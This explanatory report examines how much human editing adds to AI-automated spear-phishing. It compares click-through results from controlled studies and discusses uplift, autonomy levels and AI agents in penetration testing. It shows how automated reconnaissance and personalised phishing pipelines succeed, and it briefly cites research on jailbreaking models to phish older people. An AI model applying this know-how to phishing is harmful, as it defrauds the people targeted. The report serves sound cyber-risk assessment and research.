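# Human-Edited and Fully Automated AI Attacks: What Small Human Edits Change in Judging the Risk of AI-Enabled Cybercrime

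## What is the difference between an AI-assisted attack and a fully automated one?

In AI-enabled cybercrime, an attacker who targets computer users or networks hands part of the work to an AI system. This is usually a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes new text in response to instructions. A language model can draft a fraudulent email. Given a goal and software tools, it can also work as an agent that plans and acts over many steps, searching the web, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to try next.

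In an AI-assisted attack, a person reads, corrects or directs what the AI produces, while in a fully automated attack nobody does. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, draws a similar line between assisting an attack and executing one, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Judging the risk requires knowing at what point human work changes an attack's outcome enough to change the assessment. If a few corrections turn failed attacks into successful ones, a test of the AI working alone understates what criminals can do with it. If the corrections change almost nothing, attackers can do without the person, and the number of attacks no longer depends on how many skilled people they can find.

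### Why most of the evidence comes from phishing

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get the recipient to click a link, give up information or send money. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions, and in most of them the sender poses as somebody trustworthy. Spear phishing is written for a particular recipient, using facts about that person, and it works better but costs more. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes the attacker's old choice as "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective".

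Spear phishing used to be labour-intensive. Criminals had to do reconnaissance by hand, gathering information about each victim before an attack, as the Berlin research institute BIFOLD explains in its account of a field experiment on 7,741 people. Language models can now do both the research and the writing, so spear phishing is a good case for examining what the human contributed.

Phishing is also easy to measure. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to receive different kinds of email, point every link at a harmless page and measure the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found 56 studies that used language models to generate phishing content. Network intrusion takes much more work to study. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with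 its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They had to recruit 40 people with relevant experience, give each one an isolated copy of the same network for eight hours, and have experts check and grade the results.

### Where a person can act

A workable definition is that an attack is fully automated when an AI system produces and sends it with no person acting on the individual message or target once the system is running. People still have to build the system. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly 260 hours of development time, and people wrote the model's standing instructions. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), defines "fully automated" as covering everything from information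 gathering to delivery "without human intervention", which is true only if building the system is excluded.

A criminal might choose targets by supplying a list once, at the start, or by picking each victim by hand. Only picking by hand involves a person in every attack. In the experiment just mentioned, the targets were volunteers who had stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person, even when the name was common. A criminal's system may not start with those details.

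A person can also catch factual errors before the email is sent, such as when reconnaissance returns a profile of someone else with the target's name. This is separate from editing the text, because either the profile or the writing can have problems when the other is fine.

During a network intrusion there may be no text to edit, and the person may only approve a step that the agent proposes. Yu and colleagues logged 1,131 occasions on which the participants who had an AI agent stepped in, and sorted them into six kinds: approving, steering, checking, correcting, informing and constraining. Steering made up 544 of them and approval 193. Only 40 involved pointing out an error. (One occasion could count under more than one kind.)

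Finally, somebody may have to answer the victim's questions afterwards, keep up a conversation, or turn a stolen password into money. The click-through rate doesn't measure the success of this work, but the conversion rate does, because it is the share of clicks that end in money or access for the attacker. Heiding and colleagues left the time needed to turn a click into revenue out of their 2024 profit estimates, and warned that the estimates were probably too high as a result. In telephone fraud, this work has been the main constraint. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* that the need for human operators has traditionally limited such scams, and that synthetic voices and language models now ease that limit.

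"Human-in-the-loop" can refer to any of these jobs, so the phrase means little unless the reader knows which job the person did. A bigger problem is that in AI safety, the phrase usually refers to an overseer who keeps the system within bounds. Of the 167 people with penetration-testing experience whom Yu and colleagues surveyed, 142 would keep a person involved even if the AI could do all the technical work, and about two thirds of those gave control of risk and safety boundaries as a reason. In a criminal attack, the person works for the attacker and checks, edits or steers the AI's work to help the attack succeed, so their presence protects nobody.

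### Minor edits, substantive corrections and steering

The part of an attack that a person changes is a better guide to how much they contributed than the number of words they change.

A minor edit changes the wording or order of a message but leaves its target, facts and story as they were. Heiding and colleagues graded AI-written emails on a five-point scale that helps to separate minor edits from substantive corrections. A 5 needs no change, a 4 needs different words or phrasing, and a 3 needs some reordering, such as moving a paragraph. The edits needed at grades 4 and 3 are minor. Grades 2 and 1 go to emails that lack credibility, relevance or both. These generally need a substantive correction because they concern the wrong person, state a wrong fact or tell a story that the recipient would not believe. Swapping one name for another can be a substantive correction, even though it takes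 less time than rearranging a whole email, which is a minor edit.

Steering means that a person tells an agent, during an operation, what to pursue, change or stop. A scale for grading finished emails does not cover this. In trials by Yu and colleagues, one participant saw that the agent was stuck on one web application and sent it back to another, and the agent then got further into the network. The participant contributed a judgment about where to spend limited time, not a correction to wording or facts. After 55% of the steering instructions, however, the agent continued on the path it was already following.

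A study that pools all three under "human-in-the-loop" can mislead in either direction. If most interventions only change phrasing, the average effect will look small, even where correcting an occasional misdirected message matters a great deal. Light editing will look more valuable than it is if most interventions are corrections of that kind.

### Uplift and autonomy

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best available alternative. Autonomy is how much of an attack the system can complete without a person. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats them as related but distinct routes to harm. In the uplift route, the model multiplies what a human attacker can do, while in the autonomy route it is the main operator from reconnaissance to the final objective.

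AI-assisted and fully automated attacks differ in how autonomous the AI system is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy. At the first, the system only answers prompts. At the second, it uses tools, but a person confirms each use. At the third, it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, and at the fourth, it works for long periods with delegated authority. At the fifth, it can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A fully automated attack needs something like the fourth level, but in practice AI use often falls a little short of that. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 60 of the AI users mainly set a goal and left the agent to plan and act under supervision, and 46 of those 60 still had to step in at times.

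High autonomy does not guarantee high uplift. If a model can write phishing emails as well as an experienced fraudster without any help, it saves that fraudster time but doesn't improve the emails. The same model would help a beginner a great deal, because the beginner could not have written such emails alone. Uplift therefore depends on what the particular attacker could have done without the model.

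### The four conditions of a full comparison

The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial that compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this design. The trial measures how much the AI helps people, but it cannot measure how much people add to what the AI could do alone, because the AI is never tested without them.

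A full comparison needs four conditions, with the same kind of target and the same measure of success in each. *C* is the result of a conventional attack, such as a generic mass email. *H* is the result for a skilled person working alone, *A* for the AI alone, and *B* for the person and the AI together.

| Subtraction | What the difference answers |
|---|---|
| *H* − *C* | What does human skill add to a conventional attack? |
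| *A* − *C* | What does an attacker with no special skill gain from automation? |
| *A* − *H* | Can the AI replace the skilled person? |
| *B* − *H* | What does the AI add to a skilled person? |
| *B* − *A* | What does the person add to the AI? |

The last row concerns human editing, and it can have the opposite sign from the row above it. In an early test on 112 people, Heiding and colleagues recorded click-through rates of 74% for emails by human experts (*H*), 37% for emails by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 (*A*), and 62% for GPT-4 emails that experts had revised (*B*). *B* − *A* was 25 percentage points, which made the experts' revisions look very valuable. But *B* − *H* was −12 points, meaning the experts did better when they wrote the emails themselves. With so few people in each group, chance could account for some of either gap. In a later experiment by the same research group,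 on 101 people and with newer models, *B* − *A* was two points.

Research on human-AI teamwork has names for two of these comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where the pair beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the effects, roughly one in eleven, came with a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to test for synergy. In those, the pair did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI by about a third of a standard deviation. The papers cover many kinds of work and the results vary widely, so these averages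 don't predict results for phishing. They do give a reason to doubt that adding a competent person to a competent AI always helps.

The subtraction also fails if the two conditions differ in anything besides the person. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports on two versions of a penetration-testing system, an older one with a human operator that ran on Kimi K2.5 and a newer autonomous one that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A gap in their results could come from the operator, the model or the redesign, so the paper treats such gaps as changes in capability without assigning a cause.

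Some analysts measure uplift as a ratio, while others use the difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses it as the risk with AI divided by the baseline risk without it. If a click-through rate goes from 1% to 3%, saying it tripled sounds much more alarming than saying it rose by two percentage points.

### Better text and greater harm

A person can improve a message without making the attack any more harmful. The profit model in the 2024 paper by Heiding and colleagues helps to keep the two apart. The expected revenue from one target is

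*p* × *q* × *m*

where *p* is the probability that the target clicks, *q* is the conversion rate and *m* is the money that a successful attack brings in. Multiplying by the number of targets, *N*, gives a rough total for a campaign. Someone who edits text acts mainly on *p*, and a better-written email that leaves *p* where it was has changed only the text. Someone who deals with victims after the click acts on *q* and *m*, which an experiment that stops at the click cannot detect. And anyone who must look at every message costs the attacker wages and, when staff are few, holds down *N*.

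Suppose editing raises the click-through rate from 50% to 55%, a tenth more clicks per message. If the time spent editing cuts the number of messages by more than one eleventh, the campaign gets fewer clicks than it would without editing. But if an attacker wants one particular person's password, *N* is always one, and half an hour of checking may be worthwhile for even a small rise in *p*.

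## What happened when researchers edited AI-written phishing emails?

In the most direct test so far, editing AI-written phishing emails raised the click-through rate from 54% to 56%. Heiding and colleagues ran the experiment and released a preprint in 2024, then published the journal version in February 2026. The gain is small mainly because the editors found little to change. The result's meaning for human help in general depends on what the editors did and how much human work had already gone into the emails they left alone.

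### The 2024 experiment

The team recruited 101 volunteers through flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, the team told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or that it would record clicks, because a warning would have made people suspicious. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the team explained everything afterwards.

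They then assigned the volunteers at random to four groups:

- The generic group received an email adapted from real spam. 12% clicked. It mentioned a research event, which suited a university audience, and it did better than the 5% or less that the team had expected.
- The expert group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published guidelines on what makes people trust a message. 54% clicked.
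- The fully automated group received emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent. 54% clicked.
- The human-in-the-loop group received emails from the same tool, but two of the researchers could step in before sending. 56% clicked.

For both AI groups, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each volunteer, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on that profile.

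Two problems limit what the tie between the AI and the experts shows. Everyone in the expert group got the same email, with an offer broad enough to interest students and researchers in any field, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Heiding and colleagues expect that the experts' approach would work poorly on a larger and more varied audience. A formatting mistake also made the link cover more text than planned in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, against five of the other 13, but the numbers are too small to show that the mistake mattered. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two AI groups, since the same tool produced both sets of emails.

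### What the editors could change, and what they did

The two editors discussed how to make each email as credible and relevant as possible. They could correct the reconnaissance, the subject line or the body, and were free to change the email's language, structure and content. Their edits were small even though the experiment did not limit them to small changes.

The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails. Three quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing one or a few words, and the researchers said these "might not have been necessary". They corrected the reconnaissance in 8% of cases. When the tool had found the right person, they never saw a need to add information, and they never changed an email's persuasive approach.

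Both groups were small. The published click-through rates fit 26 people in the fully automated group and 25 in the human-in-the-loop group, although another passage of the paper reverses the two sizes. If the sizes that fit the rates are right, the editors changed the text of 12 emails, nine of them only slightly, and corrected two profiles. Fourteen people clicked in each group, so the edited emails' two-point advantage comes entirely from dividing 14 by 25 instead of 26.

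The two corrected profiles are the clearest examples of substantive edits. Even if both corrections turned a certain failure into a click, they would explain only two of the 14 clicks. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the effect of minor edits, but very little about the effect of catching misdirected emails, because there were so few of them.

The volunteers' explanations are consistent with this. About 40% of the answers in both AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the generic group. That relevance came from the profile, which existed before any emails were edited. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, and better wording does little to fix that. These figures are rough because the team sorted the answers through discussion instead of having several people classify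 them independently.

Later in the same paper, the researchers tested whether language models could recognise phishing. They put all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment into one category because the human interventions "were minor enough to make all emails similar". Emails that are nearly the same should get nearly the same click-through rates. The two people who edited the emails knew the subject well and were allowed to rewrite anything, but mostly chose not to, so the experiment does not show that recipients failed to notice thorough rewriting.

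### The human work inside the "fully automated" emails

People spent 260 hours, about five hours a week for a year, developing the tool before it produced its first fully automated email. They worked on the reconnaissance system, the connections to different companies' models, and how the tool sent emails and tracked clicks. The researchers also compared the output of several models and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they judged that its emails best combined credibility, relevance and natural language.

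Experts wrote the model's standing instructions, or prompt template, and revised them through extensive testing, but have not published them. The template drew on the same guidelines that the researchers followed when they wrote the expert email. The editors then checked each finished message against those guidelines. Since the guidelines had already shaped the text, it is not surprising that the editors found few departures from them.

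An attacker who prompts a model carelessly may get worse emails, and editing could then help more. The experiment did not test this, because it had no group whose emails came from a beginner's template. It does show that expert work on the template can replace most expert work on individual emails. The expert writes the template only once, while an editor has to read every message.

The team's software could in principle use AI-written templates and revise them based on earlier results, but in the version they tested, people wrote the templates.

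### Why the 2023 study seemed to show a large human contribution

A year earlier, human help had appeared to matter far more. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent emails to 112 university volunteers, also in four groups. One group received an ordinary phishing email from an online database. Another received an email people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message seem credible and relevant, from a book by team member Arun Vishwanath. The third group received an email written by GPT-4 alone, and the fourth received one that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad.

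The team reported each click-through rate as a range: 19–28% for the generic email, 30–44% for GPT-4 alone, 69–79% for the experts' rules and 43–81% for the combination. The ends of each range come from two ways of calculating the rate, not from a margin of error. The lower figure divides the clicks by everyone in the group. The higher figure leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message, because some of them may never have opened the phishing email. Only 77 of the 112 volunteers answered the follow-up and claimed their reward.

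Counting everyone probably understates the click rate among people who saw the email, because it treats a person who never checked their inbox as someone who resisted the attack. Counting only active people probably overstates that rate. It keeps everyone who clicked, since a click was enough to count as active, but drops people who read the email and ignored both it and the follow-up.

The combination has the widest range because so many of its recipients were silent. Both calculations use the same number of clicks, so dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the share of the group that was active. That share was about 87% for the email written using the experts' rules but only 53% for the combined email. The combined email did 26 percentage points worse than the experts' rules when all recipients are counted but two points better when only active ones are, so the ranking of the two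 depends on the method.

The gap between the combination and GPT-4 alone depends just as much on who is counted. It is 13 points among all participants and 37 among only the active ones. The 25-point gap mentioned earlier uses the midpoint of each range, as Heiding and colleagues did in their 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article.

### Did people edit the emails or improve the request?

Accounts of the 2023 study differ on what the experts did to the combined emails. The *Harvard Business Review* article says GPT-4 wrote them and they were then "edited by human experts". If so, the difference in results between the combined emails and those written by GPT-4 alone would measure the effect of editing.

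In the method section of the journal version, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues instead describe using the V-Triad to word their request to GPT-4. They tried several requests and lengths until they were satisfied with the language and the email clearly included the right details about the recipient. They also added a logo, but they do not describe rewriting any of GPT-4's text. The section on costs does refer to emails that they "modified" to follow the V-Triad, but this is a passing summary, and the logo alone could account for it.

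The method section is the better guide because it lists each step. The experts shaped the request, chose among the results and added a logo. The 2023 gap therefore measures the value of better instructions and careful selection, not of correcting a finished message. Even the email from GPT-4 alone involved some human choice, because the researchers tried several requests before settling on one.

This changes the comparison with 2024, because by then the experts' rules were in the template. The fully automated emails therefore already had the kind of help that had set the combined email apart in 2023.

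| Emails | What people contributed | Click-through rate, everyone counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 alone | Tried several requests | 30% |
| 2023, GPT-4 with experts' rules | Worded the request by the rules, chose among results, added a logo | 43% |
| 2024, fully automated | Built the tool and wrote its template by the rules | 54% |
| 2024, human-in-the-loop | The same, then checked every email and changed the text of about half | 56% |

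The 25-point and two-point gaps measure different kinds of human work, so they don't show that the value of a human in the loop fell by that much in a year. The first gap comes from putting expertise into the request, and the second from checking the output once that expertise is already there. Some of the human contribution had moved into the template, which the 2024 experiment counted as part of the machine.

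The labels have caused confusion elsewhere too. The summary of the *Harvard Business Review* article says that 60% of participants fell victim to "AI-automated phishing". In the body of the article, the fully automated emails fooled 37% of recipients, and the semi-automated ones fooled 62%. Someone who read only the summary would credit the AI alone with a result that seems to belong to the AI and the experts together.

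### How far the two years can be compared

The 2024 rates count everyone, including people who may not have looked at their email. Heiding and colleagues note in their preprint that only 60 of the 101 volunteers either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. The 2024 rates should therefore be compared with the lower ends of the 2023 ranges. On that comparison, the rate for AI working without a human editor rose from 30% in 2023 to 54% in 2024.

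The experts' own rate fell over the same period, from 69% to 54%, probably because the studies differed rather than because the experts had become less skilled. The two studies used different offers and different volunteers. In 2023, each group received a single email design, and the researchers sent it again after three days to anyone who had not clicked. Accounts of the 2024 experiment don't mention a second sending. If such differences can move the experts' rate by 15 points, they could also account for part of the AI's improvement.

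Comparing the AI with the experts within each year avoids some of this trouble. In 2023 GPT-4 alone was 39 points behind the experts, and in 2024 the fully automated emails did as well as the experts' emails. Other work from 2023 also found that people did better than AI, though not always by as much. When IBM's X-Force security team tested AI-written emails against human phishers, the human experts were still slightly better, according to Heiding and colleagues' summary. The improvement by 2024 is therefore probably real, but it reflects the newer models, the expert template and the personal profiles together, and no group in the experiment isolates the effect of any one of them.

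### From 25% to 71% needing no change

The researchers also used their five-point scale to compare how much editing the AI's emails needed in each year. For the emails they had edited, they based the grade on the changes they made. They graded the fully automated emails after the experiment, based on the changes they would have liked to make.

| Grade | What the email needed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
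| 5 | No change | 25% | 71% |
| 4 | Different words or phrasing | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | Reordering, such as moving a paragraph | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | A change to make it credible or relevant | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | Changes to make it both credible and relevant | 25% | 0% |

The kind of edit changed as well as the number. In 2023, three quarters of the emails needed a substantive correction, but in 2024 none did, and the remaining edits were minor. This is the best evidence that editing was becoming less useful, since there is less to gain from polishing an email that already works than from fixing one that doesn't.

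The 2023 column probably rests on four emails. All its percentages are multiples of 25, and the 2023 preprint prints only four emails written by GPT-4 alone, one of which went to volunteers. Neither version of the 2023 study mentions these grades, so the team presumably assigned them later. If so, "25% needed no change" means one email out of four. The 2024 column covers 51 emails. The same researchers graded both sets, knowing which was which, and the newer emails were written using the expert template and a profile of each recipient. The direction of the change is believable, but the figures don't show how fast it happened. The preprint comparing the two years nevertheless fits a straight line to their results and projects that AI models will soon outperform human experts.

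The 71% covers both AI groups, so it is compatible with the finding that the editors changed the text of 48% of the emails they handled. The remaining 29% of the 51 emails is about 15 emails. Twelve of them would be the ones the editors changed, which leaves only about three of the 26 fully automated emails that the researchers later wished they had changed. The same tool wrote both sets for randomly assigned volunteers, so the drafts should have been similar in quality. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people whose job is to improve an email will find something to change, whether or not it needs changing. That would fit the team's own doubt about whether the small changes were necessary.

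The journal version's discussion section also mistakenly compares a result for reconnaissance with one for email text. It contrasts the 88% of cases in which the tool produced accurate profiles in 2024 with the 25% of emails that earned the top grade in 2023. The matching figure for text in 2024 is 71%. There is no reconnaissance figure for 2023, when volunteers supplied their own background information in a survey.

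The 2024 reconnaissance grades suggest that a human could still have helped. The tool found the right person but little information in 8% of cases (about four of the 51 emails), and profiled the wrong person in 4% (about two). Editing only the wording would not fix either problem.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison with newer models?

The journal version appeared in 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, so one could reasonably expect a current model's emails to need even fewer minor edits, but that is an extrapolation. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison of edited and unedited AI emails with newer models.

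*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the field experiment on 7,741 people mentioned earlier, tested whether automatically personalised emails work better than generic ones. The participants were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). Using only each person's email address, the system automatically searched the web for information and generated a tailored message. The click rate for personalised emails was nearly three times that for generic ones, according to the security company Phishing Tackle. This supports the finding that automated personalisation beats a generic email, even without the affiliation and field of work that the 2024 volunteers had supplied. But the published summaries describe no group that received human-edited emails, so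 the study does not show what editing would have added.

Other recent work on AI-written phishing does not measure the effect of human editing. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) includes a test of whether 108 older volunteers click on AI-written emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written emails seemed compared with real phishing emails. The researchers chose ratings because sending such emails to real targets and measuring their success would raise serious ethical concerns, which may be one reason nobody has repeated the 2024 comparison. Ratings are a poor substitute for it because people read an email more carefully when asked to judge it than when going through their inbox.

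## How firm is the finding that minor edits add little?

The experiment included only 101 people, so its two-point gain is weak evidence about the value of editing. The data are consistent with editing helping a great deal, doing nothing or doing harm. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that rewording adds little when an email's facts and story are already right. The editors found little to change, which supports this claim more than the click-through rates do. A much larger experiment also supports it, because human-written generic emails did no better than AI-written ones, but human-written personalised emails did far better.

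### One click decides the direction

The two rates come from 14 clicks out of 26 for the fully automated emails and 14 out of 25 for the human-in-the-loop emails. Heiding and colleagues reverse the group sizes in one passage, but this is probably a slip. Their profit table gives the rate for the fully automated emails as 53.8%, which is not possible with a group of 25.

If one person fewer had clicked in the human-in-the-loop group, its rate would have been 52%, and editing would have seemed to reduce clicks.

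A confidence interval shows how much room chance leaves. It is a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a gap between two click-through rates, the calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one experiment to the next:

√(0.538 × 0.462 / 26 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 25) ≈ 0.139, or 13.9 percentage points

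The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed 2.2-point gap, from about −25 to +29 points. At those limits, editing would cut a 54% click-through rate to 29% or raise it to 83%. A method better suited to small samples gives an interval nearly as wide, from −24 to +27 points.

Two points is still the best single estimate from these data, which fit small effects better than very large ones in either direction. But the click-through rates would give someone who already believed that editing adds or subtracts ten points no reason to change their mind.

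### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A gap is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A gap can fail that test because there is no real effect or because the experiment is too small to detect one. The significance tests in the profit table don't help distinguish between these explanations, because they compare each group with the generic email and not the two AI groups with each other.

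An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Heiding and colleagues aimed for the usual 80% and calculated that they needed about 100 to 125 participants, assuming a large effect. That assumption suited the comparison between AI-written emails and generic spam, where the gap turned out to be 42 points, but not the comparison between edited and unedited versions of emails from the same tool, where nobody would expect a gap that large.

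The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gain from editing, assuming a click-through rate of 54% without editing and the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Click-through rate after editing | Gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 35 points | 25 |
| 74% | 20 points | 90 |
| 64% | 10 points | 380 |
| 59% | 5 points | 1,540 |
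| 56% | 2 points | 9,700 |

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large gain from editing. If editing added two points, an experiment of this size would show a significant difference about 5% of the time, about as often as if editing had no effect.

To show that editing makes no practical difference, Heiding and colleagues would need a different kind of test. They would have to choose a margin they consider negligible, such as five percentage points either way, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Even if editing had no effect, they would need about 2,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. They weigh the gain in quality against the cost and conclude that human intervention is "already becoming redundant". They may be right about the cost, but the click-through rates cannot establish that the gain is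 small.

### Too few substantial edits to judge

The editors did not change the text of 13 of their 25 emails. The gap between the two groups includes these unchanged emails, so it understates the effect of editing on the other 12. If changing the text raised the click rate of those 12 emails by ten percentage points, the rate for the whole group would rise by only about five.

The problem is worse for larger edits. Only about three emails had more than one or a few words changed, and the grades suggest that even those changes concerned phrasing or order, not credibility or relevance. If all three emails would have failed without the changes and succeeded with them, the group's rate would have risen by 12 points, which is well inside the confidence interval. If the two corrected profiles had also turned certain failures into clicks, the total gain would have been at most 20 points, still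 inside the interval. The experiment therefore could not have shown the value of more substantial human work even if every correction had worked.

The sample also limits the result. The volunteers were students and others connected with universities, and 28% of them worked or studied in technology and computer science. Heiding and colleagues note in the preprint that some may never have opened the email, in which case its wording couldn't have affected them. Such people would lower the rate in both groups and shrink any gap between them.

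The editors followed the same rules that had shaped the AI's instructions. An editor with a different idea of what persuades people might have changed more, for better or worse, and a criminal who writes poorly might make a good draft worse.

The tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that the unedited emails had already reached a professional standard and so left an editor little to add. Without the 11 expert emails that had the link error, the experts' rate drops to 38%, and the AI seems to have beaten them. The experts also sent everyone the same email, so the tie does not show how well an expert could do by tailoring each message.

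### Emails that a person wrote for each recipient

Czybik and colleagues made that missing comparison in a field experiment at TU Braunschweig, which they presented at USENIX Security in August 2026. They found public information online for 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. They randomly picked 100 of these to receive emails that a person had researched and written. Another 3,310 received emails personalised by an AI system. The remaining 600, and all employees without public information, received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

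| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click-through rate of 3.9%. The published rate for the AI-personalised emails is 10.0%, but the researchers calculated it by dividing clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, while for the other groups they divided by emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4% for the AI-personalised emails.

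These rates are much lower than those in the smaller trial, but the emails weren't necessarily worse. A week before the first email, the employees had received a message about phishing training, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers in the smaller trial had no such warning. Comparing groups within each experiment is more informative than comparing rates across experiments.

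A senior researcher with expertise in phishing personalised the 100 emails, spending five minutes per target collecting information from five websites and two minutes writing. The emails used the same invented senders as the AI's. The 100 targets were a random selection from the employees with public information, so they should have resembled the people who received the AI's emails. The human-written emails did better by about 14 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 22), so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. The interval reflects only chance variation among recipients. One person wrote all 100 emails, so the result may partly reflect that person's skill.

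The advantage of AI personalisation over generic emails is smaller than the headline figure. Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation "almost triples the click rate", but most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and those people clicked less often. Among employees who did have public information, 32 of the 547 delivered generic emails got a click (5.9%). The click rate for AI-personalised emails was about 1.8 times that, which is still a clear difference.

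### Why the two experiments don't contradict each other

The experiment at TU Braunschweig compares a skilled person working alone (*H*) with an AI working alone (*A*). It has no result for the two together (*B*), so it doesn't show that editing would have closed the 14-point gap.

It does show that there was room for improvement. In seven minutes, the researcher decided which facts about the target mattered and built a story around them, which is much more than a minor edit. The editors in the smaller trial could have done the same kind of work but saw no need for it. The finding that light editing adds little is therefore compatible with a large benefit from thorough human work.

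The results for generic emails fit with the idea that people contribute mainly to an email's content, not its phrasing. The human-written generic email got clicks from 4.1% of recipients and the AI-written one from 3.7%, a gap of 0.4 points with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to +1.6. If people were better at wording emails, some advantage should have appeared here too, but it appeared only when the task was to choose and use facts about a person. The comparison is imperfect because the two generic emails told different stories and the researchers chose the AI-written one from three drafts. The interval also includes a human advantage of 1.6 points, which would be large relative to a click rate of about 4%.

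The quality of the AI also matters. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware because they assumed a cautious attacker would avoid commercial services. After reviewing the emails, they concluded that the main weakness was the profiles, some of which combined details of people with similar names. In a small test with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Heiding and colleagues had used leading commercial models and an expert's template, and their tool produced accurate profiles 88% of the time. A person has more to correct when the AI is weaker, so the 14-point gap probably overstates what a person would add to a current leading model.

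In *AI Goes Phishing*, its summary of the study, the research institute BIFOLD gives three reasons why the AI's true success rate may be higher: the models were simple, the participants had advance warning, and all had received security training. Only the first matters much for the gap between human and AI, since the warning and the training applied to everyone. Nothing prevents a better model from outperforming one researcher working against the clock, although Czybik and colleagues describe the human result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve.

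The AI's emails did not work better when it had more information about the target. Employees with little or a moderate amount of public information clicked on them 12.7% and 12.1% of the time, while those with the most clicked only 6.3% of the time. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the typical email reused 17% of the words in the profile for the group with the most information and 18% for the other two. People with a large public presence may also be more wary of unexpected emails, although they responded to generic emails only slightly less often than the others. If the model did lose important details, a person could help by picking them out. The paper does not divide the human-written emails by the amount of information available, so it is unclear whether people made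 better use of long profiles.

The researchers also read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content. This check was meant to protect the recipients, not to make the emails more persuasive, and its effect on the click-through rate must have been tiny.

An experiment of this kind could directly measure the effect of editing. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 4,000 people in each group at a click-through rate of around 10%, and more than twice as many at 54%. The AI-personalised group already had nearly 4,000 people.

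### When an extra detail helps and when it hurts

Human checking helps only if AI-written emails contain mistakes that matter and that the checker can see. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to personal and work details in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for facts about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote simulated phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the name of the workplace. The later levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. The participants rated 1,436 emails.

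On average, more detail made the emails more convincing. The mean rating rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. Only the fourth level's share was clearly different from the first's. The share was about 36% at both middle levels, and chance could explain the difference from the first level.

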